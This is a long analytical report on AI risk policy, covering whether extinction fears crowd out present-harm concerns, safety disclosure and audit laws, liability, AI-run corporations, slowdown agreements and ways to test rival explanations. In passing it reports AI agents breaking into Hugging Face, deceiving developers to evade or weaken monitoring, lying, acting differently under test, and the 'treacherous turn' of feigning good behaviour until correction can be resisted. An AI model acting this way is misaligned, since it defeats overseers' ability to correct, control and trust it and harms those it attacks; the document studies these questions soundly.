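A topic's share of attention can fall even if the amount of attention it gets stays the same. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds 20 hearings on AI in a year, 18 about present harms and 2 about superintelligence. After a scare it holds 30, of which 12 are about superintelligence. The share for present harms has fallen from 90% to 60%, but there are still 18 hearings about them. If the committee had time for only 20 hearings and gave 12 to superintelligence, present harms would get 8, which is 10 fewer than before.

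Only the second is clearly a case of crowding out, and it happens because the committee's time is limited. Journalists' space, researchers' careers and foundations' budgets are limited too, though some of them can grow. But a person can be very worried about several things at once, so evidence about what the public fears isn't enough to show what happens to money or laws.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested public concern most directly, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

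Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to human existence, another's about immediate harms and the third's about benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

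If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference the headlines made. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
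| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The allowance matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

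Only one of the six results for immediate harm suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from it. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, but this result just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The third experiment did not reproduce it. Its reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the earlier one. The difference could be due to chance, or British participants might have reacted differently from American ones.

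People also started out more worried about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

The experiments measured participants' reactions immediately after five headlines, and participants could give every risk a ten. They therefore can't show whether a foundation would move its grants after months of such headlines, or whether a legislature would drop a bill on biased hiring software. Hoes was careful to tell the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in citing the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

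Researchers have done less to test the opposite accusation, that stories about immediate harms make people less afraid of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's design could test this, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms, but the regression results in their article concern the extinction headlines.

A September 2026 poll is consistent with the experiments. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports figures from Blue Rose Research, dated the day after Coxon resigned and based on about 2,300 responses. In the poll, 64% thought advanced AI was at least somewhat likely to endanger human survival one day, and 80% predicted widespread job losses over the next five to ten years. These figures add up to 144%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 44% believed both.

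The poll can't show that the scare left worry about jobs unchanged, because that would require comparable answers from before the scare. Blue Rose works with Democrats, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had accused it of asking leading questions in an earlier survey on AI.

Messages about nearer harms may even be better at getting people interested in AI policy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Coxon's posts are an obvious counterexample in terms of reach, but it is too early to know whether the interest will last.

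### Money and researchers

AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, points out that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. It objects that this funding makes superintelligence seem more urgent than democratic governance, the environment or corporate accountability.

The sum shows what one funder thinks is important. It is evidence of crowding out only if the money would otherwise have gone to the causes AlgorithmWatch names. Open Philanthropy also funds work on malaria and farm animal welfare, so the money might otherwise have gone to those.

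Funders with other priorities did not obviously cut back when human extinction from AI first became a mainstream topic in spring 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. This is only one funder and one recipient, and foundations can take more than a few months to change what they fund.

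Researchers on the two subjects seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as bias. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields.

This separation may mean that the fields recruit different kinds of people, in which case one can grow without taking researchers from the other. But young researchers might also choose between them according to where the jobs are, and co-authorship data can't show whether they do. Finding out would take a study of careers and grant applications. Either way, the separation is a drawback because some problems belong to both fields, such as the training flaw behind flattering chatbots.

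### News coverage

Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI that September, as they had at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause. Torres (2026) complained in *The Media Is Failing Us* that major outlets keep giving a platform to people such as Bostrom, Soares and Coxon without explaining the movement they belong to.

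Both describe how prominent extinction was, but neither shows what it replaced. Extinction stories could have displaced reporting on chatbot lawsuits, or on unrelated subjects such as football and tax policy. Finding out would require counting stories about present AI harms in the same newspapers before and after 8 September, and comparing them with the same weeks of an ordinary year. The count would have to allow for other news, since Meta's $17 billion settlement in August would make coverage in almost any later month look low.

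Marx, Seymour, Ahmadzai and Ball, all critics of the industry, wrote about corporate power within a month of Coxon's resignation, and each used the panic as a starting point. Their articles suggest that a scare about one danger can bring attention to the other, though not among readers who saw only the headlines about extinction.

Ball's complaint about quality is stronger than the complaint about quantity. He thought journalists had hardly questioned where the estimates came from. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that a figure above 10% was "not unreasonable", the interviewer replied only, "Wow. Oh my god."

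### Lawmakers' time

Lawmakers' time is the scarcest of these resources, and the evidence for crowding out is better here. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, gave the example of the promises the White House negotiated with leading AI companies that year. They covered only future models more powerful than any then in use, a limit OpenAI had lobbied for. The companies promised little about the reliability or economic effects of the products they were already selling.

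He also described how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, won praise from both parties in Congress by talking about the dangers of hypothetical systems while avoiding hard questions about privacy and copyright. He worried, too, that if governments treat AI as a matter of national security, they will discuss it in places where civil rights groups are not represented.

Britain's AI summit in November 2023 partly supported his view. Three of its four sessions on risk covered subjects related to extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already working on present harms. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Work on these present harms clearly lost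 its place at the institute, though ministers cited crime and national security as the reason, not superintelligence.

American policy from the same period suggests the opposite. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set rules for the most powerful models and also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses. Fear of extinction did not keep these issues out of the order, and it may have helped to get an order on AI written at all. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

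Courts run on different timetables from legislatures, so some work on corporate harm can continue when public concern shifts. For example, plaintiffs filed new suits over ChatGPT in October 2026, a month after the scare began.

Talk of superintelligence doesn't always make politicians cautious, either. According to Sinha, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that September that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence", and that whoever wins it "wins". A campaigner who persuades a government that superintelligence is possible may end up encouraging the government to build it first.

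Whether worry about losing control of AI is a distraction depends on how likely that danger is. At Hubinger's estimate of 10%, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is 800 million, and a government that believed him could not sensibly call the subject a distraction. At one in a billion, the expected number is eight. O'Shaughnessy advised leaders to concentrate on nearer problems until evidence for superintelligence appeared, and he thought AI might stall for lack of data, money or new ideas. AI has advanced far more since 2023 than he thought likely, so his advice is now weaker than his argument that attention is limited.

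### Is fear of extinction a sales strategy?

AI companies could gain from fear of AI because it might attract investors, who like to own part of something powerful. It might also lead governments to require licenses for AI developers, which would burden small companies more than large ones.

OpenAI's lobbying better fits the first explanation, that the company wanted the prestige of a dangerous product without the expense of regulation. Altman proposed licences in 2023, but only for future systems. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed. If it had wanted strict rules to keep rivals out, it should have welcomed the bill.

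Browne's account counts against the sales theory. He writes that the heads of the leading AI companies have often acknowledged the risk of extinction, but that "nowadays they prefer to cloud the issue in the hope of avoiding regulation". If the warnings were mainly good for business, the companies would have little reason to play down the risk. Amodei is an exception, since he published his warning while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

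Coxon's resignation would be an odd way to advertise AI. He said publicly that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly, and he denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan while he still worked there. Such remarks may convince investors that the technology is powerful, but they may also lead investors to expect lawsuits and bans.

Blaming the machine has also done little to protect companies so far, contrary to what Ahmadzai's argument suggests. After the agent breaches, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI, and Australia's prime minister rebuked the company, not its models.

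In November 2026 people who fear extinction from AI used that danger as an argument against Anthropic, the company that warns about it most. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

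The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They included Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for years against uncontrolled AI, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical about AI takeover. They could agree about the company's conduct while disagreeing about the danger. Some signers may have had other reasons to weaken Anthropic just before its share sale, so the statement is poor evidence about whether its leaders are sincere. It is better evidence that people don't have to choose between the two worries, because its main accusation concerns both a company's behaviour and loss of control.

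A warning of extinction could be true even if every executive who gave it did so for money. Motives matter most when the only support for a claim is the speaker's word. That is largely the case for Hubinger's 10%, a personal estimate that nobody can check. Motives matter much less for the records of the Hugging Face attack, which investigators from outside OpenAI were able to examine.

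## Would rules for companies also prevent loss of control?

Outside investigators could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access. Three American states have passed laws that require AI companies to disclose more about safety. These laws deal with loss of control more directly than most rules for companies do.

### Safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

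*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that both laws cover models whose conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The laws barely address flattering chatbots or rent-setting software. They work mainly through exposure, because employees, journalists and prosecutors can compare what a company does with what it has published promises to do.

The deadlines could make a difference. If OpenAI had been required to report the security alert of 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before agents broke into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired the day after the break-in. But California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. A separate category, which fits the October cases better, covers models that deceive their developer to get around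 its monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

Requiring reports doesn't stop a company from running a dangerous test, and the penalties are small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported these laws but now wants binding rules, with technical tests like those aircraft must pass.

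### Audits

Illinois's SB 315 goes further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could discover that a company had ignored its own safety rules, whatever kind of harm resulted. They would find it harder to establish that a model is safe, since it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Models could also become much more capable between audits. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, it will grow about tenfold in a year.

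Amodei (2026) proposed a more continuous check in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. They would report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this and has since begun working with such evaluators.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors, which Amodei cited as a precedent, work only because the government requires them. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If the company paid them, they might become as compliant as Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. If they earned far less than the company staff they worked alongside, they might hope for a job at the company. A law like Illinois's makes audits mandatory, but auditors also need pay that doesn't depend on pleasing the company they audit.

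The federal government has so far relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

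### What a company can't pay for

Liability covers many more kinds of harm. If a company has to pay for the damage it causes, it has a reason to prevent that damage, even where no regulator has told it how. But this incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

Imagine a company worth $500 billion that is considering two precautions. Each would halve a risk.

| | Ordinary harm | Catastrophe |
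|---|---|---|
| Damage if it happens | $1 billion | $100 trillion |
| Chance without the precaution | 10% | 1% |
| Chance with the precaution | 5% | 0.5% |
| Cost of the precaution | $20 million | $5 billion |
| Expected damage prevented | $50 million | $500 billion |
| Expected payout the company avoids | $50 million | $2.5 billion |

The company has a financial reason to take the first precaution but not the second. A court can't take more than the $500 billion the company is worth, so halving the risk of catastrophe reduces its expected liability by only $2.5 billion, half the cost of the precaution. For society, that precaution is worth 100 times its cost. The executives might still pay for it because the catastrophe would harm them too, but liability wouldn't be their reason, since no court would be left to impose it if everyone died.

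The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. If such near misses had a 10% chance of happening, and the $5 billion precaution halved that chance as well, each near miss would have to cost the company $50 billion before the precaution paid for itself. Damages that large would be hard to win in an American court, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and Amodei describes the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack as minimal.

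### Companies run by AI

Liability also works best when the person who pays could have prevented the harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the owners of AI agents often won't be able to prevent it, because nobody can watch every decision an agent makes. The paper compares an agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It may be right to make Walmart pay, but the law also needs a way to deter the employee.

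Courts can't do that with an AI agent today, since it owns nothing and may be one of many copies that vanish when a task ends. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own but AI would run:

1. The A-corp could hold money and computing power, sign contracts, and sue or defend itself in court.
2. Its owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried this certificate, so investigators could trace it to the owner.
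3. The manager could give other agents limited permissions. It would have reason to trust only agents that shared its goals, because others might waste or steal the A-corp's assets. A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of money.
4. If the A-corp broke the law, a court could take its assets.

The proposal doesn't require the AI to care about the law. Almost any goal takes resources, and an AI can't run without computing power. Bostrom and Russell treat this need as a danger because it gives AI systems a reason to acquire resources. Arbel and colleagues see it as leverage, because a misaligned agent that would lose its resources by committing fraud has a reason to avoid fraud, whatever it wants.

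There is some evidence that penalties influence models, but not always in the right direction. In the experiment with toner cartridges, some models broke the law more often when the prompt mentioned a small fine. Penalties are also limited by what a company owns. An A-corp with $5 million, like any other company, can't lose more than $5 million. And the courts wouldn't deter an agent that expected to escape them altogether. The threat of seizure is therefore most useful against agents that still depend on the law to protect their property.

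A-corps could also speed the transfer of economic power to AI. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human beings. A-corps would remove that restriction and let AI managers legally own property, trade and sue on a company's behalf. Owners would still receive the profits, but competition could push them to stop supervising the AI, as in the gradual disempowerment scenario.

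The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wanted to ban algorithms from running businesses because he thought they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make crimes easier to trace, and that governments could deny access to American markets and computing power to businesses that fled to countries with lax rules. This is convincing if AI agents will do most of this business anyway. But if a ban could keep people in charge, allowing A-corps would mean giving up that safeguard.

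### Would breaking up companies help?

Antitrust law restrains companies that fix prices or shut out rivals. Breaking up the largest AI companies could reduce the money and influence each can use against safety rules, but it might also add competitors to the race to build more powerful systems. Suppose each of four AI companies independently has a 5% chance of releasing a system that nobody can control. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. With eight such companies it is about 34%, before allowing for the extra pressure to cut corners on safety.

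However, smaller companies might not be able to afford the most advanced models. If splitting the companies also halved each one's chance of releasing such a system to 2.5%, the total risk would be 18%, slightly lower than before. The way governments divide a company also matters more for loss of control than the company's size. For example, separating an AI laboratory from a profitable advertising business would leave the laboratory with less money without creating another AI developer.

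### Agreements to slow down

A company that wants everyone to slow down may keep going because it doesn't trust its rivals to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Fortune (2026) reported that staff from several competing companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

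Amodei turned this into a plan in his September essay. He wrote that the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building AI had convinced him to slow down. The first step was the embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

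An agreement between frontier AI labs to pause may be illegal in the United States. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output, without considering why they were made. A company that pauses on its own is safe from this rule, but its pause may only change who is in the lead. An effective pause needs commitments, notices to rivals and compliance checks, all of which help prove an agreement exists.

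A safety defence might also fail. The Supreme Court once rejected a claim by engineers that competing on price would endanger the public. Companies that lose such cases can owe triple damages. Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had agreed to a slowdown that would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

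Amodei suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Karpf believed that Amodei was sincere but that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which Karpf considered the leader of the race. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

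Supporters of coordination can reply that it needn't give companies a general licence to collude. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary price-fixing or market-sharing. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the contributing antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from government agencies would help. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies could begin coordinating without an exemption or new legislation.

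The design of a slowdown also affects whether it entrenches the leaders. If it limits how fast every company may improve its models, the leader stays ahead. If it applies only to the most capable models, others can catch up, though this may put more companies at the frontier when the limit ends.

A law requiring all developers to stop at certain danger thresholds would largely avoid the antitrust problem, as Felstead points out, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Amodei (2026) moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Compliance costs could still be harder for newcomers to bear than for established companies, unless the law exempted small developers or helped them pay.

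### Banning superintelligence

A national law can't slow down a laboratory in another country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. People could keep using today's safe AI.

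Unlike liability, this plan doesn't depend on a company's ability to pay, and it would cover public laboratories as well as private ones, so it fits the separate-danger view better than the other measures do. It would do little about addictive products or price-fixing, and it might not prevent gradual disempowerment if permitted AI could already replace most workers.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. An enforceable agreement that included China would address the first concern, but the United States and China have not made one. Better algorithms would also make such an agreement harder to enforce, since developers could build more capable systems with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as computing power, although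 inspectors would find it much harder to detect new ideas than to count chips.

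## What observations would tell the explanations apart?

The choice between measures such as fines for careless companies and a treaty to stop superintelligence depends partly on what causes AI to misbehave. Fines won't help much if any sufficiently capable AI would misbehave, and a treaty makes little sense if careless companies are the whole problem.

### What each view predicts

Defenders of the three views have rarely written down what they expect to see, so most of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments. The last column covers the possibility that AI turns out to be an ordinary technology and neither danger grows into a catastrophe.

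| Question | Identity view | Pathway view | Separate-danger view | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does misbehaviour vary more between companies or between levels of capability? | Companies | Companies, depending on the pressure they face | Levels of capability | Companies, depending on how they use AI |
| Does it fall when oversight improves? | Yes | Yes, unless competition weakens the oversight | Yes at first, but less with each more capable system | Yes, and it keeps falling |
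| Do public or non-profit developers see it too? | Less often | Less often, unless they are racing too | Just as often at equal capability | Sometimes, when they are careless |
| Can firms still withdraw AI after harm? | Yes, but profit gives them a reason not to | Less and less, as they come to depend on it | Yes, until a system can resist | Yes |
| Does power shift slowly or in a jump? | Slowly, towards companies | Slowly, perhaps with a jump at the end | In a jump | Slowly, and people keep control |

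Some of these questions are poor tests today. All four views predict that better oversight reduces misbehaviour in current systems, so they differ only on how its effectiveness changes as models become more capable. Suppose a monitoring method stops 95% of one model's harmful actions, 80% of a more capable model's and 50% of the next one's. That decline would support the separate-danger view, even though monitoring helped every time, while a steady 95% would count against it.

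Evidence on the first question is mixed. Models differed greatly in Li and colleagues' office tasks, with no consistent trend from older models to newer ones. This suggests that the developer matters more than capability. But the 2026 breaches involved agents from four companies, so the behaviour isn't limited to one developer.

A difference between developers also wouldn't prove that profit was responsible, because one company may be better at training. Comparing companies with public laboratories would help, but the leading models all come from companies. Researchers could compare Apertus, a model Swiss public universities released in 2025, with older commercial models of similar ability. However, models this weak may not be able to do the things people worry about.

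### If AI is a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fourth possibility in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies still have to turn it into products, and people have to learn to use them and reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. They also expect people to stay in control, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

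Companies would still do harm. As the journalist Derek Thompson summarises the argument, new technologies normally create monopolies, displace some jobs and go through "an early period of safety chaos" before regulation catches up.

The economic and safety arguments are largely independent, so one could be right and the other wrong. The economic argument has held up fairly well. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, described people as taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But how offices adopt chatbots is weak evidence about what agents will do in a laboratory.

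The AI as Normal Technology newsletter's guide to the essay (2025) argues that people can control AI without first aligning it, that this doesn't look particularly hard, and that the risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. The Hugging Face attack fits the last claim poorly, since most of the agents ran on a research model that no customer could use.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a route to the internet amounts to deploying them. They could add that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. This is a fair defence of the claim that control is possible, but slow adoption can't protect anyone from an agent that escapes during testing. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that human attackers also don't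 have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before they can do damage.

### Exchanges with the forecasters of rapid progress

Narayanan and Kapoor's main opponents have been the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The two groups' records are hard to compare because they concern different things. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that in 2022 a group of proven forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario in 2021 that was much more accurate about what AI would be able to do. But he has conceded that it was mostly wrong about the effects on society, which are what Narayanan and Kapoor write about.

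In July 2025 members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) reports they agreed that AI would probably soon match experts on nearly every existing benchmark, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably in late 2029. High scores and silly mistakes over the next few years therefore can't help us tell the two views apart.

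Both groups also thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. This was too cautious for mathematics. Williams describes how AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and how a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, then proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Narayanan and Kapoor had written in advance that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, since it concerns how fast AI changes society and not how fast AI improves. That is consistent, but it means that progress in AI can't refute them unless it also has effects outside the laboratory. They have named several things that could count against them:

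- AI does much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.
- Within a decade, companies develop and deploy "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top human workers can, only faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that the normal-technology view would then have failed.
- AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this would lead to superintelligence, but they accept that it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.
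- A general-purpose personal assistant works well straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan said this would significantly change his assessment.

The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is a step towards recursive self-improvement, although people still direct the research. Narayanan still defended his position on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* in October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face attack.

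Slow change wouldn't be enough to prove the normal-technology view right. Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, points out that their best arguments are about how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction. People could still lose control of AI, but over forty years instead of four. Evidence for the normal-technology view would have to show that people can still reverse what AI does as they rely on it more.

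### Conflicting evidence, with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much an observation should change the probability of each explanation. It multiplies each explanation's probability before the observation by the chance of seeing that observation if the explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose exactly one of three explanations of why agents misbehave is right: companies are careless and nothing is wrong with the agents, the agents are misaligned whoever builds them, or pressure on companies produces misaligned agents. Someone with no idea which is right might give each a probability of one third. They then learn that misbehaviour falls as oversight improves, and that very different developers see the same behaviour at equal capability. All the likelihoods in the table are invented.

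| | Company failure only | Machine misalignment only | Company pressure producing misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that misbehaviour falls as oversight improves | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability after seeing this | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Chance that very different developers see the same behaviour | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Probability after seeing both | 32% | 32% | 36% |

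For the last row, the products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They add up to 0.44, and 0.16 is 36% of that.

The two observations favor different explanations, so together they leave the probabilities almost where they started. Someone reasoning correctly from the observation about oversight alone would give company failure a probability of 54%. They would give machine misalignment the same probability if they had only the observation about the different developers.

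Company pressure is slightly more probable than the other explanations only because it made both observations moderately likely. If its two likelihoods were each 0.5 instead of 0.4, its probability would be 47%, and if they were each 0.3, its probability would be 24%, the lowest of all the explanations. Nobody knows the real likelihoods well enough to choose between these results.

The calculation also treats the two observations as independent once the explanation is known. They might not have been in 2026, because one contractor's mistake may account for some of the resemblance between developers. If allowing for this changed the second set of likelihoods to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.45, the final probabilities would be 50%, 18% and 32%, making company failure clearly the most probable explanation.

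Training copies of one model for different purposes could help tell the explanations apart. Suppose the copies trained to win customers misbehaved far more than those trained to be accurate. If this result had a probability of 0.1 under company failure, 0.2 under machine misalignment and 0.8 under company pressure, the probabilities of the three explanations would change from 32%, 32% and 36% to 8%, 16% and 75%. Real incidents often have several causes, though, so researchers would do better to estimate how much each one contributes than to look for a single cause.

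### Evidence that may come too late

Some evidence might come too late to use. A system that would rather not be corrected, but can't yet prevent it, has a reason to behave well until it can. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". People would therefore see good behaviour from a weak system whether it was aligned or waiting until it could prevent correction.

Years without a serious incident are therefore weak evidence against the separate-danger view. Suppose the chance of such a year is 90% if that view is right and 95% if AI is a normal technology. If the two views start out equally likely, ten quiet years in a row would lower the probability of the separate-danger view from 50% to 37%. A single year with a serious incident would raise it from 50% to 67%.

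The second figure depends on incidents being rarer if the view is wrong. If careless companies would cause incidents just as often, a breach wouldn't change the odds. So people who dismiss the quiet years can count a breach as evidence for their view only if they can explain why it would have been less likely under the other explanations.

The loss-of-control view can be tested before control is lost, because its defenders point to several earlier signs that might not have appeared. In an interview quoted by Prospect, Kokotajlo said "We're catching our AIs lying", and that this went against both the systems' instructions and the purpose of their training. Others point to agents that weaken their own monitoring, as OpenAI's did, or to AI speeding up AI research.

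It is less clear what would reassure people who worry about loss of control. *AI 2027* suggests that it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI once somebody has rigorously shown that it is aligned or under adequate control, but says that nobody seems close to showing this. It also predicts that other methods of control will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep working. Researchers can test this now by checking whether weaker monitors keep catching stronger models. A good result would still leave doubts, because models sometimes recognise a test and no test today can include a system far more capable than its supervisors.

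A fixed list of warning signs may also leave out the one that matters. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities people hadn't considered in advance. His forecasts also show that a single year can settle little. In November, he wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

Even an ordinary statistical comparison can take too long. Suppose a group of companies under heavy commercial pressure causes four serious incidents a year, and an equally active group under less pressure causes two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 68 incidents. At six a year, collecting them would take more than 11 years. If near misses were ten times as common and showed the same two-to-one ratio, counting them instead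 would cut the wait to about 14 months.

People disagree about what to do in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions need a stronger justification when nobody has yet demonstrated the harm they are meant to prevent, and that drastic measures would make things worse if AI is a normal technology. Their argument is sensible for harms that people can repair afterwards, but it works badly for loss of control, because the first event to demonstrate that harm might be the catastrophe itself.

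### Records that would help

**Incident reports.** Incident counts like METR's are hard to interpret unless we know what share of incidents each company detects. Suppose one company has 20 incidents and detects 90% of them, while another, running the same number of agents, has 40 and detects 30%. The first will report 18 and the second 12, so the company with more incidents will look safer. To correct for this, outside testers could stage harmless examples of misbehaviour and measure what share each company catches.

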